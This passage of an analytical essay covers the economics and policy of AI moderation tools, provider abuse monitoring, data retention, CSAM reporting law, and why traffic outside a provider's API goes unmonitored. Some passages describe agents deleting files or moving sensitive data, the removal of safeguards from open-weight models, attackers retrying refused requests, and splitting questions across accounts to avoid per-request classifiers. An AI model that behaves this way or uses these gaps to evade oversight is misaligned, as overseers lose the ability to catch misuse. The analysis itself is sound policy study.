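For most developers, a filter costs little compared with the model. For example, an app might send the model 1,000 tokens, including its instructions and the earlier conversation, and get back a 1,500-character answer. For its standard filter, Amazon would bill one unit for the user's message and two for the answer, or $450 per million exchanges. On AWS's prices, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's larger models, would cost about $17,900 for those exchanges, so the filter would add 2.5% to the cost of the model.

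The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $715, and the filter would add more than 60% to that. If the filter's price deters anyone, it is probably developers who run cheap models for large numbers of users who pay little or nothing, including the developers of many children's apps.

People cost more than either. At the low threshold in the earlier example, a million messages produced 91 hours of review, or about $1,800 at $20 an hour. A free classifier doesn't remove the need for this review, or for someone to choose and test the thresholds and decide who gets the alert when a child writes something frightening at 11 p.m.

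Providers can reduce the technical part of this work. OpenAI now returns scores along with a model's answer, and Mistral AI lets developers set moderation rules in the request to the model, so they don't have to write their own threshold code. This may help a small team more than saving $150 would.

Adoption data would help separate the effect of price from that of effort, but little of it is public. When OpenAI upgraded its endpoint in 2024, it named Grammarly and the audio company ElevenLabs as users but gave no usage figures. Mistral's move from a paid model to a free one would be a good natural experiment if Mistral published its traffic from before and after the change.

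The best-documented case is Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues attribute its spread partly to its price, but also to its timing, its simple scores, Google's reputation and how many others already used it. Free tools can clearly spread widely, but it is unknown how far Perspective would have spread at Amazon's prices.

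### What sharing costs the provider

OpenAI built its classifier partly for itself. Markov and colleagues presented the endpoint as a way for developers to benefit from the company's "infrastructure investments", and OpenAI runs similar models inside its own products. The expensive work of finding and labelling rare examples doesn't have to be repeated for each new developer, but every call still uses computing power.

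Safety reasoning took up 16% of computing power in some of OpenAI's launches, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost of running the free endpoint. It is the top of a range, and it covers Safety Reasoner, not the small classifiers behind the endpoint. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for safety, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

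Rental prices give a better idea of what a reasoning classifier costs. AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, and $0.15 and $0.60 for the larger one. With a 500-token policy, a 50-token message and 200 to 1,000 tokens of reasoning per check, a million checks would cost roughly $80 to $240 on the smaller model and $200 to $680 on the larger. That is in the same range as Amazon's and Microsoft's ordinary filters. If a fast classifier first picked out the 10,890 suspicious messages from the earlier example, checking them all with the larger model would cost less than $8.

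These sums are small for one app but not for a service as popular as Perspective. Running 500 million checks a day would cost about $900,000 a year at Google's price for short messages, and at least $14 million with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. A provider's own costs are presumably lower than these retail prices. Even so, offering a tool for free is cheap only if it needs little computing power or somebody limits its use.

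### How OpenAI's terms changed

OpenAI at first limited use based on where the text came from. In August 2022 it charged for content from outside its own API, as SiliconANGLE reported, and it later prohibited such content.

Some developers found this hard to understand. In the forum thread *Can the moderation API be used or non OpenAI related content?*, a developer who wanted to check posts by an app's users asked why OpenAI should forbid it. The developer argued that open-source models were more likely to produce sexual content, so their output needed checking too. Another member replied that a bed-and-breakfast lends its bicycles to guests, not to everyone who needs to get somewhere. That is a fair defence of limiting a perk to customers, but a weak one for limiting a tool that OpenAI had presented as part of making the whole AI ecosystem safer.

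The documentation then changed to "free to use for most developers". A member who compared the two versions in *Can I use Open AI Moderation API agaist non-Open AI content?* found that OpenAI had also changed the endpoint's stated purpose from checking whether text complied with OpenAI's usage policies to checking whether it was potentially harmful. Members guessed that OpenAI was preparing to charge heavy users, but in September 2024 it made its new moderation model free for all developers, with rate limits that depended on their usage tier.

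Those terms still apply in substance. OpenAI's current guide calls the endpoint free without qualification, while its *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* says it is free "for OpenAI API users" and doesn't count towards their monthly limits. The two statements probably mean the same thing, since every caller needs an OpenAI API key.

OpenAI now limits the quantity of text instead. Its *omni-moderation* allows free-tier accounts 5,000 requests a day and 10,000 tokens a minute, while the top tier gets 5,000 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute. Checking a million messages on the free tier would take 200 days. The token limit allows about 200 short messages a minute, which a popular homework app could exceed after school.

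Accounts move up the tiers as they send more requests and spend more on the API. A developer who runs another company's model and uses OpenAI only for moderation spends nothing there, so they may stay near the bottom. The moderation endpoint is free for everyone, but OpenAI's paying customers get higher usage limits.

### When a free tool closes

The premise that free supply does no harm of its own is the hardest of the four to settle, and the main evidence against it is the closure of Perspective API. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to falling demand for a standalone tool and its own "new challenges", and offers no direct help with migration.

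In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread among people who run online forums, one participant wrote that Perspective was the only toxicity tool they had. Others suggested replacing it with a general language model.

Researchers have lost more, because they need scores they can compare over many years. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Even before the closure, Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving users a version number to cite. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a related benchmark changed. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can keep studying it, but nobody will be able to score new texts with it.

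They conclude that "Free is not the same as sustainable" and that OpenAI's moderation endpoint recreates the same dependence. One of their complaints is that developers call the endpoint by a single name, omni-moderation-latest, and the model behind that name may change. This is only partly fair, because OpenAI also lists a dated version that developers can lock in, though it can retire that version at any time.

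Charging for a tool doesn't guarantee its survival either. Mistral retired its paid moderation model on 31 March 2026, weeks after releasing the free one. Still, revenue gives a company a reason to keep a service going, and a paying customer may have a contract to rely on. An app developer also loses less than a researcher when a tool is retired. The developer needs a filter that will work next month, but it doesn't have to give the same scores as in 2019, and the developer can switch after a few days of testing and setting new thresholds.

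### One company's definition of harm

A free tool also spreads its maker's idea of what is harmful. Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point to evidence that toxic posts often keep people reading and replying, so the definition was doubtful even for its original purpose. Researchers nevertheless used Jigsaw's toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models.

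AI companies such as Google removed text from their training data when Perspective flagged it, and researchers then used Perspective to grade language models. Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. The filtered text would therefore contain less of both, and a test based on Perspective would not reveal the loss. The errors also varied by language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

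OpenAI's thirteen fixed categories could spread in the same way. A paid tool with fixed categories has the same fault, but a free tool spreads faster, and a rival with a better definition has trouble selling it against a free product.

### Ties to one provider, and a substitute for vetting

Free tools can also tie developers to the company that makes them. OpenAI returns scores and answers together only for its own models, and it gives higher rate limits to developers who spend money with it. A developer who leaves would have to write new code and might drop to a lower limit.

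The paid tools are less restrictive about which models developers can use. Google says Model Armor works with any language model, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, on any cloud. Developers can also use Amazon's guardrails on OpenAI and Google models that run elsewhere, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. A company that charges for each check has a reason to accept text from any model. OpenAI's standalone endpoint also accepts text from any model, so developers who want to avoid being tied to one provider can use it, but they lose the convenience of combined scores.

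A provider might also offer the tool instead of finding out who its customers are, because vetting takes staff time for every new account, while one more classifier user costs almost nothing. But the provider can't learn from a classifier whether a toy maker has anyone to read the alerts, or whether the company calls the endpoint at all. This is a good reason not to accept a free tool as evidence that a provider is careful. That doesn't justify charging for the tool, since a provider could neglect vetting just as easily while selling it.

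### What open licences solve

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially. ROOST, the non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release, argued in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) that the model is now a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That is right in the sense that matters most to users of Perspective, because existing copies will keep working if OpenAI stops supporting the model, and other companies can continue to host them, as Amazon already does.

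An open model that applies a written policy also reduces any one company's control over what counts as harmful. A forum for suicide survivors can allow discussion of cutting, while a school can forbid it. Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* (2026) describes a smaller open-weight model of this type, which applies the developer's policies to both text and images. With several such models available, a developer can switch models and keep the same policy, although the new model may interpret it differently.

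Hartmann and colleagues are less impressed. Whoever writes the policy now decides what counts as harm, and developers track their policies no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models. A developer in a hurry will probably copy OpenAI's ready-made policies, so OpenAI's definitions would still spread, though people can now read and edit them.

A licence also doesn't pay for upkeep. Slang changes, so a model slowly gets worse unless someone retrains it. ROOST started a community where developers and researchers share their experience of using open safety models. This should help with writing policies, but it doesn't fund retraining. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the funding so that none of them can end a service by leaving. They cite Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. They also ask Jigsaw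 to release Perspective's models and labelling guidelines, which would cost Jigsaw very little.

Open models also move the running costs to the developer. This matters little to a company with engineers and its own servers. For two people with a homework app, OpenAI's hosted endpoint is still much easier. Their best protection in case OpenAI closes the endpoint may be an open model that they have tested but don't normally use.

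### Optional, on by default, or compulsory

When a safety tool is free, developers still decide whether to use it. Those who worry about harm will use it, but they were already the most likely to take precautions. A careless developer's end users get no protection. The advantage is that developers with unusual needs keep full control, and the provider doesn't block harmless messages by mistake.

A provider can instead switch a filter on for everyone. Microsoft does this for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure, its cloud platform. By default, Microsoft blocks prompts and answers that its classifiers rate as medium severity or above for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Developers can change the thresholds. Unlike a price cut on an optional tool, a default filter protects users even when the developer has never thought about moderation.

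But blocking is a crude response to a child in distress. Microsoft's definitions rate a request for advice about thoughts of self-harm as low severity, which the default filter allows, and wishes about suicide as medium, which it blocks. "I can't do this, I want to die" could be rated either way. If Azure blocks it, the app receives an error code, and unless the developer has planned for that, the girl may see only a notice that something went wrong. Microsoft has trained and tested these text filters specifically in eight languages, so the default may give less protection to a pupil writing in Swahili.

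Azure's filter is also close to compulsory for most customers. Anyone can set it to block only high-severity content, but turning it partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed" customers, who have a closer relationship with the company, can apply, and Microsoft has not been accepting new ones. A compulsory filter stops developers from switching it off out of laziness, to save time or to misuse the model.

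It also stops some who have good reasons. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a start-up that handles sensitive material and had already relaxed the filter as far as it could. Azure blocked a prompt that the team could find nothing dangerous in, and kept blocking it after they removed every doubtful passage. Microsoft refused their request for an exemption, giving "Unmanaged" as the reason. This is one customer's account, and Microsoft may have seen something in the prompt that the team didn't. But the reason it gave concerned the type of customer, not the merits of the case. Services that deal with abuse survivors, court records or suicide prevention could easily have the same problem.

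Some of these developers will leave. The one who wanted OpenAI's endpoint for an app's own posts chose an open-source model instead, partly because they feared OpenAI would ban the account over content the app meant to allow. On a private server, that developer can run whatever filter they like, or none. A strict rule can therefore make the provider's service safer while moving the most sensitive conversations to servers with no filter.

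For an ordinary app, a default filter with adjustable thresholds seems the best of the three options, because it covers careless developers and lets careful ones change it. A mandatory filter makes sense for narrow categories with almost no legitimate use, such as sexual content involving children. For anything broader, it needs an appeals process that small companies can use. The free endpoint is still useful because a default filter covers only models on the provider's own platform, and developers who use models elsewhere can still send text to a free tool.

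## What a provider can see on its own API

A provider sees the most when a developer uses its model through its own API, because every request must reach the provider in readable form for the model to process it. How much the provider learns from a request depends on how long it keeps the text and what else the developer sends with it.

### From a request to a ban

When the pupil's message about fractions reaches OpenAI, automated classifiers score the request for risk. The answer normally starts to appear at once, but if a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI sometimes delays it to run more checks. The text then appears slightly late if the request passes, or not at all if it fails. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the delay, so an end user may not be able to tell a safety check from a slow connection.

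By default, OpenAI also records the exchange in its abuse-monitoring log, so it can return to a conversation that seemed innocent if a later one raises suspicion. It usually keeps these logs for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), a contract on personal data, allowed it to keep API data longer only when the law required it. OpenAI now also keeps logs longer when it considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

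People can read only a small part of such a log. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day and uses the low threshold from the earlier example, which flagged 10,890 messages in a million. Reviewing each flag for 30 seconds would take more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. Providers therefore automate most decisions. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account of Anthropic's methods, describes rules and thresholds that trigger action automatically. Anthropic's reviewers decide borderline cases and check the classifiers' work.

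The penalties, from warnings to a loss of access, usually fall on the developer's account, since the developer is the customer.

OpenAI keeps its abuse logs to enforce its rules and limit harmful uses. This monitoring isn't meant to help the girl with the fractions, because a child in distress isn't breaking a rule. Even if a reviewer read her message and worried about her, OpenAI could only contact the developer, because it would have no address for her.

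OpenAI also monitors agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software. *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting things. On OpenAI's Responses API, the system monitors every request to the models it covers, but it can stop a conversation only if the developer's set-up lets it recognise the next request as a continuation. It doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface, where only OpenAI's other safety checks apply. The system also works after the fact, so an agent may already have deleted files by the time the alert arrives.

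### What OpenAI keeps

Customers can apply to OpenAI to keep their content out of the abuse log, under either Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention (ZDR). The two options differ in how they treat application state, the data OpenAI stores to make a feature work. For example, the Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days by default.

| | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
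|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in the abuse log | Up to 30 days, sometimes longer | No | No |
| Stored responses | At least 30 days, unless the developer opts out | Same as default | No |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Kept for human review | Kept for human review | Kept for human review |

A homework app on Modified Abuse Monitoring could therefore still have weeks of pupils' conversations stored on OpenAI's computers, though not in the abuse log. Even on a ZDR account, some features that don't support ZDR can keep data, including one that stores whole conversations until the developer deletes them. OpenAI may also hold encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours, to avoid reprocessing the same text if it comes in again.

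Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers still score each request as it passes through, but OpenAI's staff can't read the content afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks on ZDR traffic assess each interaction separately.

Calls to the free moderation endpoint stay out of the abuse log even on the default terms, and OpenAI lists no other retention for them. On these terms, the tool doesn't by itself give OpenAI a record of what customers check. OpenAI has to count the calls to enforce its rate limits, so it could presumably notice an account that generates a million answers and never sends one to the endpoint. But that developer might be checking them with another tool, such as Google's filter or gpt-oss-safeguard running on its own server.

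With the newer option of getting scores along with an answer, the request goes instead to an endpoint that generates text, so by default the message can enter the abuse log.

### Images of child sexual abuse

OpenAI scans the images and files that developers send to its main text and image endpoints. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). It makes this exception because US law requires it to report such material.

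The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires an online service with "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and increased the time companies must preserve what they report from 90 days to a year. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $600,000 the first time, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. These larger companies face up to $1 million for repeat failures.

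US law expressly rules out any duty for companies to monitor customers or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material. Congress has amended other parts of the statute since 2018, but Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* lists no changes to this clause after that year.

A duty to search could make prosecutions harder, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable government searches, and a company that searched on government orders might count as the government's agent. Defendants already argue this about voluntary searches. *Second Circuit clarifies that independent actions taken by ECSPs to rout out CSAM*, a note by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, describes how a defendant named Guard tried to exclude evidence that the messaging app Kik had found. The court rejected his argument but agreed that NCMEC is a governmental entity,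 which the firm thinks may invite more challenges.

Courts have also limited what the police may do with a company's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* discusses a ruling that investigators should have had a warrant before opening email attachments that Google had flagged. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) reports that another appeals court held in *United States v. Lowers* that the Fourth Amendment limits the government even when users have accepted terms that let a company scan their files.

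So a company has to report what it knows about, but it can largely decide how much to find out. OpenAI has chosen to scan uploads, but its exception to zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover text, even though an adult can entice a child entirely in writing. If such a conversation ran through a ZDR customer's app, a classifier might flag it, but OpenAI wouldn't have kept the text for a reviewer to read.

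Developers need their own checks for these images. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns them that the moderation endpoint is no substitute for dedicated detection, and recommends hash matching. Hash-matching software computes a digital fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This works even if someone has resized or compressed the image, but it can't find new images. Developers need a classifier to detect those.

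This statute concerns sexual exploitation only. It doesn't require OpenAI to report that a child has written that she wants to die.

### Signs of misuse in a customer's traffic

An abuse image is illegal whoever sends it. With most other content, the provider has to work out what the customer is doing, which may be hard to tell from one request. Javadi and colleagues proposed "misuse indicators", which are signs in a customer's usage that justify a closer look. Their examples come from face and object recognition.

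| Sign | Possible meaning | What the provider has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Very frequent face-detection requests | Mass surveillance | Request counts, which it already has for billing |
| Many faces in one image | Surveillance of crowds | The result of each request |
| Many different faces over time | Mass surveillance | Past results, and possibly the images |
| Repeated searches for one person | Tracking of an individual | Past images and results |
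| Certain objects, such as placards | Screening of protests | Results, ideally from several services |

A provider can count requests with almost no extra work, but to find out whether a customer is tracking one particular person, it has to keep records of what the customer sent.

Javadi and colleagues suggested comparing a customer's behaviour with its own past to detect misuse that nobody has foreseen. This can produce false alarms. A homework app might get almost no use in August and heavy use in September, and a provider that didn't know about school holidays could find the jump suspicious. The researchers describe the signs as grounds for investigation, not proof.

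*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, later tested two of these ideas using clustering, which sorts similar items into groups. Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same person produce similar lists, so the number of groups is an estimate of how many different people's faces a customer has analysed. The paper reported that this method showed promise, and that clustering customers' usage patterns could separate common from unusual behaviour. Neither method was tested on conversations with a language model.

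I would expect counting to work less well there.

A surveillance system has to process many faces, but someone may need to ask a dangerous question only once. A popular homework app can also send as many requests as a spam operation.

European privacy law complicates this kind of monitoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as health information. Javadi and colleagues thought a provider would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned before monitoring such data. But the provider can't tell which messages are sensitive, or whom to ask for consent, without first processing the messages.

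They also argued that a provider that monitors traffic is probably a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning the party that decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the duties. In its 2024 addendum, OpenAI instead described itself as a "processor" acting on the developer's instructions, and listed abuse monitoring among the things it did on the developer's behalf. That description is a little strained, since OpenAI decides what to look for and may use the results against the developer. US law is more permissive. It generally leaves companies enough flexibility to monitor their own services, according to LawAI, a research institute for law and AI.

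### What a hashed identifier adds

A provider can learn more from these signs if it can tell end users apart. To do this, OpenAI relies on an optional safety identifier, usually a hashed email address or username. The same address always produces the same string, but nobody can simply reverse the hash to recover the address. OpenAI can then see that one person sent forty of the day's requests without learning who they are.

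When a developer sends an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can connect several suspicious requests, tell the developer which user sent them and block that user alone. Without identifiers, one user's behaviour can affect the whole app. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many providers, and its *User tracking* documentation warns that requests without an identifier all share one identity for the account, so a block that one end user triggers can affect everyone.

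Hashing an email address does not reliably hide it. Someone who has a list of email addresses and knows which hash function the developer used can hash every address and look for a match. Developers can prevent this by adding a secret value to the address before hashing it.

The user identifier is only as reliable as the developer's account system. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session identifier, so the same person may look like someone new on each visit. A blocked user can open another account, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent. A developer who is misusing the model could invent a new identifier for every request, so that each one would seem to OpenAI to come from a different person.

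### What stays hidden

Even with identifiers and full logs, OpenAI doesn't know the girl is thirteen. It leaves identity checks to developers and suggests they make users log in or, for more security, ask for a credit card or ID. Her spelling and homework are clues to her age, but a teacher testing the app might type the same things.

The provider also sees little of the product around the model. The developer's instructions may describe a friendly maths tutor without mentioning that the tutor speaks from inside a soft toy, or that nobody reads the alerts at weekends. The LessWrong forum post *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* gives an example from computer security. Code that checks whether your own firewall is set up correctly is identical to code that checks whether someone else's is set up badly, so the provider would have to know whose firewall it was to recognise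 misuse.

OpenAI also can't see what happens to an answer after the API returns it. Its log might contain a cheerful hint about common denominators, but the developer's software might have withheld that hint and shown the girl a helpline number instead. The app might have cut off a careful reply after the first sentence. A harmless-looking product review in the log might appear on a shop's website under 500 different names.

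### Harmless questions that add up

Some misuse doesn't show in any single request. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example given to the news site Axios, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Students and system administrators ask such questions all the time. The LessWrong post gives a similar example. Buying duct tape, zip ties or a prepaid phone isn't odd, but a shopkeeper might wonder about a customer who bought all three.

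Some invented numbers show how much the combination can matter. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is planning a break-in, and that this user is five times as likely as anyone else to ask each of five questions. If the questions are independent, then after *n* of them

odds of a planned break-in = (1 / 9,999) × 5ⁿ.

After one question, the chance that the user is malicious is about 1 in 2,000, far too low to justify any action. After all five, it is about 24%, high enough for someone to review the questions, though the user would still probably be innocent. The true figure would be lower than 24% because the questions aren't independent. An administrator protecting her own network might well ask all five.

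A classifier that scores each request separately doesn't combine evidence across requests. It assigns a probability of 1 in 2,000 to each of five requests and lets them all through.

Ordinary ZDR has this weakness mainly across conversations. Within one conversation, a developer's software usually resends the earlier turns with each new message, so a classifier can read them together. If the five questions come in separate conversations, OpenAI has kept no text from the first four to compare with the fifth. It may still receive a limited signal when a classifier flags something, but no classifier does in this example.

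Logs help only if the provider can connect the requests. If someone waits six weeks between questions, a 30-day log will usually have deleted the first before the second arrives, and someone who uses several accounts may look like several people. Despite these limits, Anthropic requires business customers of some models to accept 30-day retention, and OpenAI has developed a way to scan logs that stay under the customer's control, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Neither approach would catch someone who asked each question of a different company's model, because each provider would have only one harmless request.

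## Why traffic outside the provider's API is out of sight

A provider can analyse only the requests that reach it, and developers have several ways to use AI without sending it any. When a provider says it "cannot" monitor that traffic, it could mean that it has no technical access because the text never reaches its computers, no legal right to text it could technically obtain, or no practical way to work out who sent the text and what it is for. A new contract can remove some of these obstacles, but not all.

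| Route | Who holds the readable text | What still reaches the provider | Main obstacle | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's closed model on a cloud platform | The developer and the cloud platform | Usually no text, perhaps some statistics | The contract | The cloud platform shares prompts, with the customer's agreement |
| An open-weight model on the developer's own machines | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer sends it | No technical access | The developer volunteers its logs |
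| A competitor's model in the same product | The developer and the competitor | Only requests to the provider's own model | No technical access to the rest | The companies exchange information |
| Access resold by an intermediary | The developer, the reseller and the provider | Full requests, under the reseller's account | No practical way to identify the sender | The reseller identifies its customers, or the provider detects the reseller |

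### Closed models on a cloud platform

If the homework app used Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the pupil's message would travel to AWS over an encrypted connection. AWS's computers would decrypt it, run Claude on it and send back the hint about denominators. Anthropic would receive nothing, because it can't get into the accounts where AWS runs Claude and AWS has agreed not to pass the text on. The encryption isn't the reason, since the text is readable inside AWS.

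AWS does its own monitoring for misuse on Bedrock. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated system in which no person read the prompts or answers. Classifiers labelled them by type of harm, and AWS searched the results for recurring behaviour. AWS could share the classifiers' statistics with a model's maker, so Anthropic might have learned that violent content on Bedrock was rising without seeing any examples.

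The current version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* no longer mentions sharing statistics, and it allows some human review. AWS's practice now depends on the model. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps traffic its classifiers flag for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it. Anthropic's Fable models normally come with the stricter terms described earlier, which cover all traffic and allow human review. If AWS suspects a violation, it can email the customer to ask how they use the service and can suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply. It may also block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to NCMEC.

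The cloud provider monitors this traffic, but the company that made the model does not. AWS can compare a Bedrock customer with other Bedrock customers but not with customers on Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic can't compare its API customers with those on Bedrock.

OpenAI's models on Azure work in a similar way. Microsoft states that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, and that the models Microsoft hosts don't interact with any service OpenAI runs. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, which AI models do by default. If a person needs to look, an authorised Microsoft employee retrieves the flagged requests by their ID numbers.

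Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers find something suspicious. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard terms are exempt by default.

When a developer uses Claude through AWS, the contract determines which company handles the data. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and keeps the data. On the newer Claude Platform on AWS, the developer still logs in and pays through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS describes the difference the same way.

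The location of the computers doesn't determine who can read the text. Claude also runs on Microsoft's computers, but Anthropic operates the model there and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag content on this service for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team.

| Service | Who operates the model | Who may review suspicious prompts |
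|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud, August 2026 | Google | Google and Anthropic |

On cloud platforms, then, when a model provider cannot monitor traffic, it is usually because it has agreed not to. AWS has already changed its policy once. In June 2026 it required customers of two new Anthropic models to share their prompts with Anthropic, but it has since dropped the requirement. The Bedrock setting that authorised sharing still exists, but AWS no longer shares anything because of it.

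### What the law allows

Anthropic can't get the homework app's prompts just by asking AWS, because AWS holds them on its customer's behalf. Under the GDPR, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. Google Cloud similarly promises to process customers' data only as they instruct. If a processor starts using the data for its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal basis.

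A model maker that gains access to data through a cloud platform becomes one of the companies responsible for it. When AWS introduced its sharing requirement, the security research firm Securosis wrote that Anthropic would become a sub-processor, meaning a company that handles data on behalf of another processor. Customers would have to amend their data-processing agreements, update their records and lists of sub-processors, and reconsider the legal basis for each use. If the homework app had promised schools that only AWS would process pupils' messages, it would also have to go back to every school.

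Securosis noted that Anthropic's staff and classifiers might still be able to read data kept in AWS's storage. It also worried that the US government could demand the data from Anthropic. That objection is weaker, since the government could already demand it from AWS, which is also an American company.

With the right contracts and notices, a model maker can lawfully receive prompts, as Anthropic does in Microsoft Foundry. Some customers won't accept that. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. At the time, Foundry had no option to keep Claude's processing within Europe, which may have mattered to the bank as much as Anthropic receiving the prompts.

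Interception law applies when someone captures a communication on its way to someone else. A provider is normally the intended recipient of requests to its own API, so reading them isn't eavesdropping in the ordinary sense, but tapping the connection between the homework app and a competitor's model would be. US federal law generally allows interception if one party consents, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive generally requires the consent of the users concerned.

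In practice, tapping the connection would also produce only encrypted text. To get this traffic lawfully, a provider would have to persuade the developer to send a copy, and the developer may first need permission from its users or their parents.

### Models on the developer's own machines

The software that runs an open-weight model often comes from someone other than the model's maker, and it can run the model without sending anything to the maker. If the homework app runs one of OpenAI's open-weight models on its own server, OpenAI receives none of the traffic and so cannot monitor it, even if its policies and the law would allow it to.

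A maker could include software that reports back, but developers could avoid it by running the model with different software or on a machine with no internet connection. A licence could require developers to hand over their logs, but those with something to hide would be the least likely to comply. A new licence for later versions also doesn't recall the copies people already have.

The maker can still learn a little about how people use its model by looking at download counts, reading news reports, or trying out a public chatbot and guessing which model is behind it. But testing a chatbot gives the maker a record of only its own conversation, not those of other users, including children.

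People can also alter the model. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the creator of one tool for removing safeguards says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have had 13 million downloads.

If a developer runs an open-weight model on a cloud platform instead, at least one other company handles the text. But on Bedrock, AWS exempts gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard from the retention rule it applies to OpenAI's closed models, so even a flagged conversation may leave no record for AWS to examine later.

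The lack of monitoring mattered less when open-weight models were far behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that the gap with leading American models had narrowed to just over four months. If that is right, a customer banned by every American provider could still use a model about as capable as the ones those providers offered a few months earlier. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are also approaching the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, which gives attackers more options outside monitored services.

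Attackers are already using them. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which tracks dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. Loui said that many of these groups did well enough with older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and could try again when a model refused. A long series of refusals on a provider's API would be a reason to investigate the account, but nobody outside the group would know about refusals on a private server.

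Someone may still notice what the group does with the answers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, after organisations in several sectors reported incidents to it. Its officials said that fast automated attacks create a lot of activity for defenders to detect. Victims' records can therefore make up for some of what providers can't see.

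This doesn't help much with harm inside a conversation. If a self-run tutor gives the girl a cruel answer, there is no hacked company to report it. The only record may be on the developer's server, and the developer may never read it.

### Several companies' models in one product

A developer can also use models from several providers in the same app. The homework app might use an OpenAI model to explain fractions and a Google model to read photographed worksheets. If the pupil writes "I want to die" in the margin of her worksheet, the message goes to Google, and OpenAI doesn't receive it unless the developer's software copies it into the tutor's prompt.

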